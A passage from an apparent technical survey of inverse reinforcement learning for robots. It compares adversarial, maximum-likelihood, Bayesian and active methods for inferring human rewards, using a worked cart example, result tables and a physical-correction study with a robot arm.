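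A theorem in the paper covers continuous actions. If the robot's short action sequences match the person's to within a fixed error at every step, the mismatch in the states they visit grows at most linearly with the length of the task. The corresponding error for behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the length. But the theorem assumes that the algorithm achieves these close matches, and it doesn't guarantee that the reward is correct. A short window may also hide the reason for an action. If someone takes a long detour to avoid a crowded doorway that lies beyond the window, the reward has to account for the first steps of the detour some other way.

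### Adversarial training and its instability

Adversarial methods turn the inference into a game between a reward and a policy:

min over π, max over r: E_person[Σ r] − E_π[Σ r] − H(π)

Training adjusts the reward to score the person's behaviour well above the robot's. It also adjusts the policy to close that gap while keeping the policy's entropy H(π), a measure of its randomness, as high as possible. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a well-known related method, a classifier learns to distinguish demonstrations from the robot's behaviour, and the robot learns to behave in ways the classifier mistakes for demonstrations. Neither side needs an explicit normaliser, and both can use neural networks and continuous actions.

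The cart shows why such a game can be unstable. Suppose θ can range from 0 to 10 and each side responds as strongly as possible to the other. At θ = 1, the robot's average squared distance from the mark is 0.5, while the person's is 0.1875. The reward that best separates them puts the highest weight on distance, so θ jumps to 10. The robot's average squared distance then falls to 0.05, which is less than the person's. The best separating weight becomes 0, which gives the robot no reason to approach the mark. θ then jumps back to 10, and it keeps alternating between 0 and 10 without settling at 3.

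Practical implementations take smaller steps, which reduces the swings without removing their cause. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, attribute the instability to brittle approximations and high sensitivity to settings the designer must choose. Recovering the reward itself is also difficult because the classifier's output changes as the robot improves, so the final classifier depends on the robot's policy and on the dynamics of the training environment. According to Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, earlier convergence theorems for GAIL show only that the learned policy becomes indistinguishable from the demonstrator's on average, and do not address whether the reward is recovered.

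### One policy step, one reward step

Zeng and colleagues' 2022 algorithm keeps the maximum-likelihood objective but updates the policy and the reward once each per round, instead of solving a full planning problem for every candidate reward. The robot first evaluates its current policy under the current reward and makes better actions exponentially more likely. It then estimates the likelihood gradient from one demonstration and one run of the new policy, and moves the reward parameters a small step in that direction. The direction is slightly wrong because the policy gets only one update per round, but the algorithm works if the reward changes slowly enough for the policy to stay nearly optimal for it.

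The cart has only one step, so a single policy update is already exact. With unlimited data and a step size of 4, θ goes from 1 to 2.25, then 2.49, then 2.64, and reaches 2.9 after about seven rounds. Near the solution, however, any step size above 32 makes each correction overshoot by more than the last.

Zeng and colleagues prove that the squared gradient of the log-likelihood, averaged over K rounds, shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. With a neural network reward, the algorithm therefore approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the network's parameters have almost no effect on the likelihood. With a linear reward, it approaches the highest possible likelihood.

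The reward with the highest likelihood may still not be the true one, as the cart's overestimate from a single push shows. The theorem's setup also sums over a list of actions, and Liu and Zhu (2024) state in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the analysis does not hold for continuous states and actions. The practical version replaces the exact policy update with a few steps of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous control, so the theorem doesn't cover the robotics experiments.

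In the most informative of those experiments, Zeng and colleagues inferred a reward from one demonstration by a simulated four-legged robot, then used it to train a disabled version of the robot with different dynamics. The disabled robot scored 188 under the true reward, compared with 320 when trained directly on the true reward and 130 when trained on a reward from an adversarial method. The inferred reward had captured something useful about the task but missed a good deal.

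### Limiting how far the reward moves

The 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues seeks a guarantee that every reward update helps. Their framework, trust region reward optimization, freezes the robot's current policy and considers how the gap between the person's total reward and the robot's would change under a new reward. Call this quantity ℓ_old(θ), and let ℓ(θ) be the true log-likelihood. They prove that

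ℓ(θ) ≥ ℓ_old(θ) − Cε

where ε is the largest change in reward at any state and action, and C is a constant that depends on the number of actions, the size of the rewards and the discount factor γ. The two sides are equal at the current reward. Choosing the θ that maximises the right-hand side therefore can't lower the likelihood. The proof assumes a finite number of actions and an exactly optimal policy at each round. C grows with the number of actions, so the bound is empty when actions are continuous.

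Even with finitely many actions, the guarantee is very weak. If no reward changes by more than ε, ℓ_old can rise by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is always less than the penalty Cε when C is the constant in the theorem. The best choice is then to leave the reward unchanged, which is why the likelihood never falls. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large and say this makes the updates excessively small.

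The practical algorithm, proximal inverse reward optimization (PIRO), still limits each step but no longer uses the constant. Instead, it penalises the overall change in reward on sampled states and actions. The penalty becomes stronger for the next round if the reward has changed more than a chosen target, and weaker if it has changed much less. PIRO also updates the policy several times before changing the reward again. This addresses the cause of the swings in the cart game, since θ can no longer jump from 0 to 10, but the theorem no longer applies.

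Chen and colleagues tested PIRO on nine simulated control tasks, using a single demonstration for all but one. It outscored every other method on eight. On the largest of three mazes for a four-legged robot, PIRO scored 8.8 against the demonstrator's 11.5, and the next-best method scored 3.4. Turning a pen with a simulated hand remained hard even with ten demonstrations, with a score of 254 against 1,062.5. PIRO's learning curves were steadier than most but still fluctuated in the mazes.

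Rankings like these are less reliable than they look. Three of the papers tested several of the same methods on a simulated two-legged walker, using demonstrations from the same public source. The table includes f-IRL, which fits a reward by matching the states the demonstrator visits.

| Method | Zeng and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 5,344 | 5,344 | 5,525 |
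| GAIL | 1,113 | 1,023 | 4,158 |
| f-IRL | 4,464 | 4,483 | 244 |
| Single-loop maximum likelihood | 4,505 | 5,182 | 4,795 |
| PIRO | not tested | not tested | 5,644 |

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GAIL did well and f-IRL failed almost completely. The other two papers found the reverse. Chen and colleagues standardised the batch sizes and training lengths, which may account for some of the difference. Single-loop maximum likelihood did reasonably well in all three papers, which is better evidence for it than ranking first in any one table. The scores use the true reward to measure how well the robot walks, and a robot can walk well even when the learned reward is inaccurate.

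### Guarantees for neural rewards

The 2025 analysis by Zhang and colleagues shows that local solutions become less of a problem in very wide networks. As a network with one hidden layer gets wider, each weight changes less during training, and the output becomes almost a linear function of the weights. The log-likelihood is then approximately concave, as it is for a linear reward, so a stationary point has close to the highest possible likelihood.

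Zhang and colleagues also remove the assumption that the robot can evaluate its policy exactly. Their single-loop algorithm makes one approximate value update per round and still converges, but the number of rounds grows as 1/ε⁸ for an error of ε. Halving the error therefore takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many in Zeng and colleagues' analysis. Zhang and colleagues' theorem allows continuous states but only finitely many actions.

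The paper bounds the difference in likelihood between the true reward and the learned one. This is weaker than recovering the true reward, as the paper describes its result, because different rewards can have the same likelihood. Two rewards that differ only by a constant are an example. The stated number of demonstrations is also hard to believe. It falls with the square of the network's width, so a wide enough network would supposedly need only one demonstration to come close to the true reward's likelihood.

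Zhang and colleagues' experiments used continuous actions and networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, neither of which fits the theorem's assumptions. The algorithm still did well, scoring 5,075 from one demonstration on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, compared with the demonstrator's 5,098.

### Learning before the movement ends

All of these methods require at least one complete demonstration, but a robot sharing a corridor with someone needs a reward estimate while the person is still walking. Liu and Zhu's 2024 algorithm therefore updates the reward after every observed state and action, again with one policy step and one reward step.

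Liu and Zhu use the robot's current policy to complete the person's unfinished trajectory. The robot starts from the person's latest state and action, predicts the rest, and compares the completed trajectory with one it generates entirely by itself. The predicted part matters less as the robot observes more of the real movement. Comparing only the unfinished trajectory with the first part of the robot's own would treat the latest observation as the end of the episode, so the robot would have to infer a reward that explains the movement without reference to where it is heading.

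A few steps of one movement provide little data, so the algorithm also pulls the reward parameters towards values that worked well on related tasks. In the HalfCheetah experiment, the robot had to infer a target speed after training on 50 tasks with other speeds. It performed about as well as the demonstrator after seeing 400 of the demonstration's 1,000 steps. Without this pull, it needed more than 900. The versions that compared only unfinished trajectories failed even after seeing all 1,000 steps.

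Liu and Zhu also simulated an armed attacker crossing a building towards a target. After 80 of the 140 steps, the learned policy reached the attacker's goal every time, which in principle leaves some time to move people out of the way.

Their convergence theorem allows continuous actions. It bounds the gradient of the average loss over time and, for linear rewards, the extra loss compared with the best fixed reward in hindsight. But the loss discounts later observations, so their gradients shrink geometrically and the average gradient approaches zero for any estimate that stays within fixed limits. The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem, but the test speeds fell within the range of the training speeds. Someone with a goal unlike any in the earlier tasks would probably have to walk much further before the robot inferred their destination.

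## Bayesian inference over rewards

For a single push of 0.75, maximum likelihood returns only θ ≈ 8.66, even though the true value of 3 explains the push nearly as well. Bayesian inference instead assigns a probability to every candidate reward. This lets the robot measure its uncertainty, so it can act cautiously or ask for another demonstration.

### From prior to posterior

The robot begins with a prior, p(R), which gives the probability of each reward before the person does anything. The likelihood, p(D | R), is the probability of the demonstrations D if R is the true reward, and it usually comes from the noisily rational model. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior:

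p(R | D) = p(D | R) p(R) / p(D)

The denominator adds up the numerator over all the rewards, so that the posterior probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the robot watching the cart considers only θ = 1, 3 and 9, and starts by giving them equal probability. It knows, as before, that β = 1 and that the weight on effort is 1. The likelihood of a push u is the Gaussian density found earlier:

p(u | θ) = √((1 + θ)/π) exp(−(1 + θ)(u − θ/(1 + θ))²)

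| θ | Prior | Likelihood of a push of 0.75 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.704 | 0.216 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 1.128 | 0.346 |
| 9 | 0.333 | 1.425 | 0.437 |

The likelihoods are densities, so they can exceed 1. The most probable value is θ = 9 because its pushes are more tightly clustered, even though 0.75 is the best push only for θ = 3. But no value has even half of the probability, so a single demonstration is not enough to determine θ.

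If the next push is 0.6, the probabilities become 0.20, 0.42 and 0.38, and the true value becomes the most probable. On average, about six pushes make θ = 3 twenty times as likely as θ = 9, and about 14 make it twenty times as likely as θ = 1. This assumes that the noisily rational model is right. If it isn't, the posterior can concentrate on a wrong reward.

The prior matters most when there are few demonstrations. If a robot initially gave θ = 3 a probability of 0.6 and the other two values 0.2 each, the first push would raise the probability of θ = 3 to 0.61. Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors for problems where each state has its own reward in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). A uniform prior suits a designer with no opinion about the rewards, while a prior concentrated around zero suits tasks where most states have little reward. If a few states are goals and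 the rest are worth little, they suggest a prior with one peak at low rewards and another at high ones.

### Acting on an uncertain reward

Suppose the robot now has to push the cart for the person after seeing only the push of 0.75. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the robot does better on average by acting optimally for the posterior mean of the reward than for its most probable value. This is because the expected total reward of any fixed policy is linear in the reward, so the policy's average score over all the candidates equals its score under their average. The mean of θ is 5.19, which gives a push of 0.84, while the most probable value, θ = 9, gives a push of 0.9.

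The robot can also limit its regret, the true reward it loses by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. For the cart, the regret of a push v is (1 + θ)(v − θ/(1 + θ))².

| Rule for choosing the push | Push | Regret if θ = 1 | Regret if θ = 3 | Regret if θ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the most probable θ | 0.90 | 0.320 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Maximise the average reward | 0.84 | 0.229 | 0.031 | 0.038 |
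| Minimise the worst regret | 0.78 | 0.153 | 0.003 | 0.153 |

A cautious robot can also guard against low total reward instead of high regret, which leads to a different push. Whenever the cart misses the mark, the reward is lowest if θ = 9, so a robot that maximises its worst-case reward pushes by 0.9. The designer of a risk-averse robot therefore has to choose between guarding against low reward and guarding against high regret.

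Most work on robots uses milder versions of these rules. The 95% value-at-risk is a loss that the robot has at most a 5% chance of exceeding. Conditional value-at-risk is the average outcome in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%.

### A random walk over rewards

With three candidates, the robot can calculate the posterior by hand. If every state has its own reward, there are far too many candidates to list, and the usual solution is to draw samples from the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, does this with a random walk on a grid of possible rewards:

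1. Start with a random reward and find the best policy for it.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward on the grid and calculate the value of each action under it.
3. If the old policy is no longer optimal, plan again, starting from the old policy.
4. Move to the new reward if its posterior probability is higher. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one.
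5. Return to step 2.

Over a long run, the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. In the cart example, it would always accept a move from θ = 1 to θ = 9 and accept the reverse about half the time (0.216/0.437 = 0.49). Since only the ratio matters, the robot never has to compute p(D).

On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, PolicyWalk estimated the true reward more accurately than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm, and its policies lost less reward. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that the walk converges quickly under a uniform prior if the largest possible reward shrinks in proportion as the number of states grows. But with rewards that small, the demonstrations can change the prior by no more than a fixed factor, so the theorem covers only fairly uninformative data.

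The planning in step 3 takes the most computation. Replanning takes a few quick steps on a small grid, but in a large problem the robot may have to train a neural network for each proposal. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this training can take hours and that the sampler would have to repeat it thousands of times. Maximum-entropy inference also requires repeated planning, but Rawat and Rust note that it solves a convex problem with a single solution, whereas the sampler has to explore the whole posterior.

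The rationality coefficient β also affects how well the walk works. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) explains that if β is too low, rewards that fit the data badly can look more plausible than the true one. If β is too high, even similar rewards have very different likelihoods, so the walk gets stuck and the prior has little influence.

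When demonstrations come from several people who want different things, fitting one reward to all of them produces an average that represents nobody, according to *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026). The paper's sampler sorts the demonstrations into groups, each with its own reward, and infers the number of groups from the data, though each sample still requires planning.

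### AVRIL's faster approximation

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The designer chooses a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and the algorithm finds the member closest to the posterior. AVRIL, the method that Chan and van der Schaar introduced, trains two neural networks together. One gives a mean and variance for the reward, which define a distribution q. The other gives a single action value Q(s, a) for each state and action. Training maximises the sum, over the demonstrated steps, of

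log[exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))] − KL(q ‖ p) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))

The first term is the log-likelihood of the person's action. The second keeps q close to the prior p, using KL to measure how far apart the two distributions are. The third links the two networks by requiring the reward implied by the action values, Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), to be likely under q. Here γ is the discount factor and λ sets the weight of this requirement. AVRIL trains in minutes because it doesn't have to solve a separate planning problem.

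AVRIL saves computation by dropping part of the uncertainty. Each candidate reward has its own action values, so uncertainty about the reward should carry over to the action values. AVRIL keeps only one set of action values and requires the reward distribution to agree with it. This makes the distribution too narrow and gives the robot no measure of how uncertain it should be about the best action.

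On hospital records, AVRIL predicted clinicians' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than the other methods. The clinicians' true preferences were unknown, so this could not test whether AVRIL's posterior over rewards was accurate.

### ValueWalk works backwards from action values

Finding action values from a reward takes planning, but going the other way takes one line:

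R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

The Bellman equation can be rearranged to calculate rewards from action values. If an action is worth 8 in total, the best action in the next state is worth 10 and γ = 0.9, then the immediate reward must be 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) uses this to avoid planning altogether. Its algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes action values instead of rewards. It calculates the likelihood directly from those values, uses the rearranged equation to find the reward, and evaluates that reward under the prior. The samples still come from the posterior over rewards, provided the calculation corrects for the change of variables.

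Because ValueWalk doesn't plan inside each step, it can also compute the posterior's gradient easily. This lets it use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses the gradient to propose distant but still plausible values. Bajgar and colleagues also ran PolicyWalk with this sampler, to separate the sampler's effect from that of removing the planning. The table shows the seconds each method needed per effective sample, a measure in which near-duplicate samples count for less.

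| Method | Grid of 9 states | Grid of 36 states | Grid of 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian sampling | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, the better sampler made PolicyWalk 13 times as fast, and working with action values gave a further 24-fold speedup. On the smallest grid, the PolicyWalk and ValueWalk posteriors were statistically indistinguishable. AVRIL's posterior was far narrower and gave extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and an obstacle. The ValueWalk samples also revealed an ambiguity that a single estimate would hide. The person might have headed for the final square because it was rewarding, or because every other square was unpleasant and reaching the final one ended the episode.

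For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the weights of a small neural network that outputs action values. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on balancing a pole, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft, with 1 to 15 demonstrations of each. ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations than AVRIL to roughly match the demonstrator. On the spacecraft task with little data, AVRIL gave held-out actions an average log-probability of about −10, or a probability of about 0.00005, even though there were only four possible actions. But ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours per run, compared with one to five minutes for AVRIL.

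### QVIRL and its Gaussian action values

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (QVIRL), published by Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues in August 2026, combines ValueWalk's reversal with AVRIL's use of optimisation. It models all the action values as jointly Gaussian. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers called an embedding. The more similar two embeddings are, the more strongly their action values are correlated. These correlations matter because adding the same amount to every action value in a state doesn't change what the person is likely to do. The demonstrations can therefore determine the differences between action values while leaving their overall level uncertain.

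The Bellman step needs the largest action value in the next state, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses an approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961, which replaces the maximum with a Gaussian of matching mean and variance. For two action values with means μ₁ and μ₂, the mean of the larger one is

μ₁Φ(ν) + μ₂Φ(−ν) + ωΦ′(ν), with ν = (μ₁ − μ₂)/ω

where ω is the standard deviation of their difference, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution and Φ′ is its density. With more actions, the method compares the first two, then compares the result with the third, and so on. Two independent action values with mean 0 and variance 1 have a maximum with mean 0.56 and variance 0.68. A simpler version of QVIRL uses only the action with the highest mean, which would give 0 here instead of 0.56. It would therefore overestimate the reward of the step before.

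After this replacement, the reward is a linear combination of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too. Training minimises

loss = −Σ log p(a | s) + KL(q_R ‖ p_R)

where the sum covers the demonstrated actions, q_R is the reward distribution that the action values imply and p_R is the prior. The probability p(a | s) has to average the noisily rational model over the uncertain action values. This has no exact formula either, so QVIRL uses

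p(a | s) ≈ 1 / Σ_b exp(−β(μ_a − μ_b) / √(1 + 3β²v_ab/π²))

where v_ab is the variance of the difference between the values of actions a and b. Uncertainty makes the prediction less definite. Suppose β = 2 and one of two actions is better by 1. The person chooses it with probability 0.88 if the robot is certain of the difference, but the robot's prediction falls to 0.70 if the standard deviation of the difference is 2.

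In continuous spaces, QVIRL evaluates the second term of the loss on batches of demonstrated steps and, if available, other steps from the environment. The designer must choose how much weight to give that term. AVRIL has a similar difficulty with λ: in one small test, a value of 0.1 left its posterior almost the same as the prior, while 0.5 shrank it nearly to a point. Bajgar and colleagues describe QVIRL as much less sensitive to this choice.

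One test of the posterior itself compared QVIRL and AVRIL on 100 random grids of 64 states, each with five demonstrations of five steps, using ValueWalk's samples as the reference. Scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for the best policy under the true reward.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward falls inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Distance of the reward posterior from ValueWalk's | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
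| Distance of the predicted actions from ValueWalk's | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Score when maximising the average reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
| Score when risk-averse | 75.8 | 66.9 | 36.7 |

QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward about 90% of the time, as they should. AVRIL's contained it barely half the time, so a robot relying on AVRIL would be badly overconfident about the reward. QVIRL's advantage was much smaller for predicted actions.

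The evidence for risk-averse behaviour is weaker. The risk-averse policies maximised the average return in the worst 10% of cases. When Bajgar and colleagues evaluated QVIRL's policies on ValueWalk's posterior, risk aversion raised that return only from 49.0 to 49.7, with standard errors of about 3 to 4, and lowered the average return across all cases from 106 to 90. QVIRL probably doesn't model the unlikely, bad rewards accurately enough for risk aversion to help.

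Caution did change the decision sensibly in a simpler example, where the robot could reach a goal by crossing a square with an unknown reward or by going around it. The route through the square was worth 8.0 on average and the detour 5.2, so a robot maximising the average would cross the square. Subtracting two standard deviations reduced the direct route's value to 2.7, so the cautious robot went around.

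On larger tasks, QVIRL learned to land the spacecraft and drive on a simulated highway from fewer demonstrations than the other methods needed, although they caught up when given more demonstrations. It also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, using 20 demonstrations of each. In Pong, QVIRL scored 19.7, behaviour cloning 19.1 and AVRIL −5.2, while IQ-Learn, which learns one set of action values and has no posterior, scored 20.0. In Space Invaders, QVIRL scored 701, IQ-Learn 740, AVRIL 658 and behaviour cloning 597. QVIRL played no better than IQ-Learn but predicted held-out actions far better, with an average log-probability in Pong of −2.1, compared with −12.4 for IQ-Learn. Apart from the Atari games, each run took 2 to 15 minutes on a single processor core.

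All these runs used the correct β. In a separate test with wrong values, Bajgar and colleagues found that slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality was safer than overestimating it. With very few demonstrations, an underestimate worked better than the true value.

### Continuous states, discrete actions

Most of these methods can handle a person who moves through continuous space, but not one who chooses from a continuous range of pushes.

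| Method | States | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | finite | finite |
| AVRIL | continuous | discrete |
| ValueWalk | continuous | discrete in every experiment; continuous version only sketched |
| QVIRL | continuous | discrete |

AVRIL and QVIRL both sum over a list of actions to compute the likelihood, and QVIRL also takes a maximum over that list. Even the spacecraft has only four actions, and the highway driver picks from commands such as changing lane or slowing down. Bajgar and colleagues suggest extending ValueWalk by replacing the sum with an integral estimated from sampled actions. They expect simple sampling to work only when actions have few dimensions, for the same reason that grids fail in large spaces.

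The cart example avoids this difficulty because its normaliser has an exact formula and only one weight is unknown. A robot whose reward depends on a few features can do something similar by combining a prior with one of the approximate likelihoods for continuous movement, then updating the posterior each time a person pushes it. This approach does not learn the flexible neural network rewards that AVRIL and QVIRL were built to learn.

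### Choosing the next demonstration

A robot that is uncertain about a person's reward function can ask for the demonstration that would help it most. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) gives the example of a person who places a vase in the centre of a table. The person may want the vase in the centre or above a particular cup, or may not care where it goes. Moving the cup and asking for another demonstration would help distinguish these explanations, whereas repeating the same demonstration would not.

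In the cart example, the robot can move the mark. Suppose that after the first push of 0.75, it asks the person to push towards a mark at 4. The best pushes for θ = 1, 3 and 9 are now 2, 3 and 3.6, which are much further apart than before, while the noise is unchanged. If the person pushes by 3, the probability of θ = 3 rises from 0.35 to 0.90. A mark at 0 would be a poor choice because the best push would be zero for every θ.

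One way to choose which demonstration to request is to maximise the expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty about the reward. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) calls this rule Reward-EIG. It may use demonstrations to learn details that don't affect what the robot does, such as exactly how bad an obstacle is when the robot already avoids it. The paper's other rule, PAC-EIG, instead seeks information about whether each of the robot's planned actions is optimal, nearly optimal or clearly worse than an alternative.

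A simpler rule, under which the robot requests a demonstration wherever the person's next action is hardest to predict, can fail completely. Bajgar and colleagues built a grid with a jail that nobody can leave, where every action is equally good. The person's actions there stay unpredictable however much the robot learns, so the robot requested a demonstration in the jail every time and learned nothing useful. Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

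On a larger grid with two starting points, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the robot is expected to visit reached zero regret within 50 queries, ahead of the other rules. When the robot could start anywhere, rules that targeted the reward did about as well as rules that targeted regret.

Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations, but it is far too loose to use for planning. For a grid of 100 states with five actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and the settings of the two-start experiment, the bound is about nine trillion. It also grows with roughly the seventh power of the number of actions, so it is infinite when actions are continuous.

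Under ActiveVaR, a rule from Brown and colleagues, the robot asks about the situation where the value-at-risk of its regret is highest. It would also choose the distant mark for the cart, because regret grows with the square of the distance. In one grid test, random queries required 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss below 0.01. ActiveVaR took about 0.01 seconds to choose a query, while a method based on information gain took 866 seconds, although each of that method's queries was more informative.

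Brown and colleagues also tested ActiveVaR on setting a table, where the person chooses a continuous position for a vase or a spoon in a single step, as in the cart task. The robot considered 50 random arrangements of the other objects and asked about the one with the highest value-at-risk for its placement error. In 100 simulated trials with known rewards, this led to smaller errors than asking about random arrangements.

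Active query selection depends on a good posterior. When Bajgar and colleagues used Reward-EIG on small grids, QVIRL improved almost as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten queries. QVIRL also learned the spacecraft task faster with either Reward-EIG or ActiveVaR than with random queries. These experiments used simulated demonstrators who acted as they normally would. A person deliberately teaching a robot might exaggerate a push to make their goal clearer, and the robot would then need a different likelihood.

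The robot can use the same posterior to decide when to stop asking. ActiveVaR stops once the highest value-at-risk falls below a threshold the designer sets. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses the threshold either as regret relative to the best possible performance or as a percentage improvement over an existing policy. In its user study, robots using these thresholds reached the performance users asked for without needing perfect demonstrations or too many of them.

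## Learning from physical contact with the robot

A person can change a robot arm's movement by pushing it. Most controllers treat the push as a disturbance, but *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) treats it as evidence that the robot has the wrong reward. In the paper's example, a robot carries a coffee mug too high above a table, and a person pushes the arm down. A conventional controller gives way like a spring and then returns to its old path, so the person has to keep pushing until the robot finishes. The robot in the paper updates its reward weights while it is still moving and carries the mug lower for the rest of the way.

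### From a push to a new weight

The reward is a weighted sum of features minus a penalty on the person's effort:

r = θ·φ(x, u_R, u_H) − λ‖u_H‖²

Here x is the position and velocity of the arm, u_R is the torque from the robot's motors, u_H is the torque from the person, and λ sets the cost of effort. The person knows the weights θ but the robot does not. The robot therefore faces a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which part of the state (here θ) is hidden. Each push is an observation of θ, and a noisily rational person produces it with probability

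p(u_H | x, u_R, θ) ∝ exp Q(x, u_R + u_H; θ)

Q is the total reward from now on if the arm moves with the combined torque and the robot then acts perfectly. An ideal robot would keep a full posterior over θ and choose movements partly to learn more about θ. This takes too much computation for a moving arm, so Bajcsy and colleagues make several approximations.

| Full problem | Approximation | Cost |
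|---|---|---|
| Plan for what future pushes will reveal | Assume that θ becomes known at the next step | The robot never moves in order to learn |
| Keep a posterior over θ | Keep only the most probable θ | The robot has no measure of its uncertainty |
| Find the best action for every state | Plan one trajectory and track it with a controller that yields to pushes | The robot has to replan after each update |
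| Score the push by its Q value | Score the trajectory that the push implies | The implied trajectory may be wrong |
| Integrate over all the trajectories the person might want | Approximate the integral around the planned trajectory | The estimate is good only for small changes |

To find the implied trajectory, the robot deforms its plan:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H

ξ_R is the planned trajectory and ξ_H is the one the person seems to want. U_H contains the person's torque at the current moment and zeros at all other times, and μ sets the size of the deformation. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the push over the neighbouring parts of the trajectory. Bajcsy and colleagues base A on acceleration, which keeps the new path smooth. With five waypoints between fixed ends, for example, a push that moves the middle one by 26 mm moves its neighbours by 20 mm and the outer two by 9 mm.

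Let f(ξ) be the list of feature totals along a trajectory. The robot assumes that

p(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ∝ exp(θ·f(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

The second term replaces the effort penalty, since a larger deformation takes a harder push. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate the normaliser locally, much as Levine and Koltun do, but without the terms for slope and curvature. This makes the log-likelihood

θ·[f(ξ_H) − f(ξ_R)] − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²

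plus a constant. It is linear in θ, so on its own it would favour infinitely large weights. A Gaussian prior with variance α, centred on the robot's initial guess, prevents this. The most probable weights after each push are then

θ_new = θ_old + α[f(ξ_H) − f(ξ_R)]

If the deformed trajectory stays closer to the table than the planned one, the robot increases the weight on staying low. It then replans the rest of the movement with the new weights, and repeats the update at every time step while the person pushes.

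Suppose the robot is now moving the cart and estimates that θ = 1, so it plans a push of 0.5. The person, whose θ is 3, moves the cart on to 0.75. The distance feature rises from −0.25 to −0.0625, and with α = 4 the estimate rises to 1.75. If the person corrects every new plan to 0.75, the estimate rises to 2.03, then 2.21, and gradually approaches 3. Unlike the maximum likelihood estimate from a perfect push, this estimate does not overshoot the person's θ, because the update has no curvature term to favour sharp peaks.

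Real people leave small errors uncorrected, and the corrections they do make vary. At θ = 2.03 the robot plans a push of 0.67, and if the person doesn't correct an error of 0.08, the estimate stays there. The update treats a missing correction as no evidence, although it suggests that the plan is nearly right. Random errors in the corrections cause a larger bias. If the corrected pushes scatter around 0.75 as widely as the person's own pushes did, and α is small, the estimate settles near 1.31, the same underestimate that came from matching a noise-free trajectory to noisy demonstrations.

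### Ten people correct a robot arm

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a seven-joint robot arm that carried a cup for 15 seconds. The arm started each of three tasks with a wrong reward, which made it tilt the cup, carry it too high or pass over a laptop. Participants attempted each task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that yielded to pushes and then returned to its plan. Because the researchers chose the true reward themselves and showed participants the ideal movement beforehand, they could score every attempt against a known standard.

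When the robot learned, participants used less total effort, spent less time pushing and got a better path (p < 0.0001 for each). On seven-point scales, their ratings rose from 1.7 to 5.1 for how well the robot understood them and from 1.8 to 4.8 for the robot as a collaborator. They found the learning robot no easier to anticipate. One participant said that after a hard push the robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

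Large differences are unsurprising because the other robot could not learn at all. The learning robot also had only two features to weigh, speed and the one that needed correcting, which made a push hard to misinterpret. The study compared the resulting paths but did not report how close the learned weights came to the true ones.

The deformation changes where the arm goes but not how fast it moves, so the method cannot learn that someone wants the robot to slow down near an obstacle. *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning* (Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues, 2023) applied the same update to complete demonstrations, in which the person guides the arm from start to goal, and kept separate weights for path and speed. In a simulated comparison using one demonstration, only its method slowed the robot near the obstacle in new layouts.

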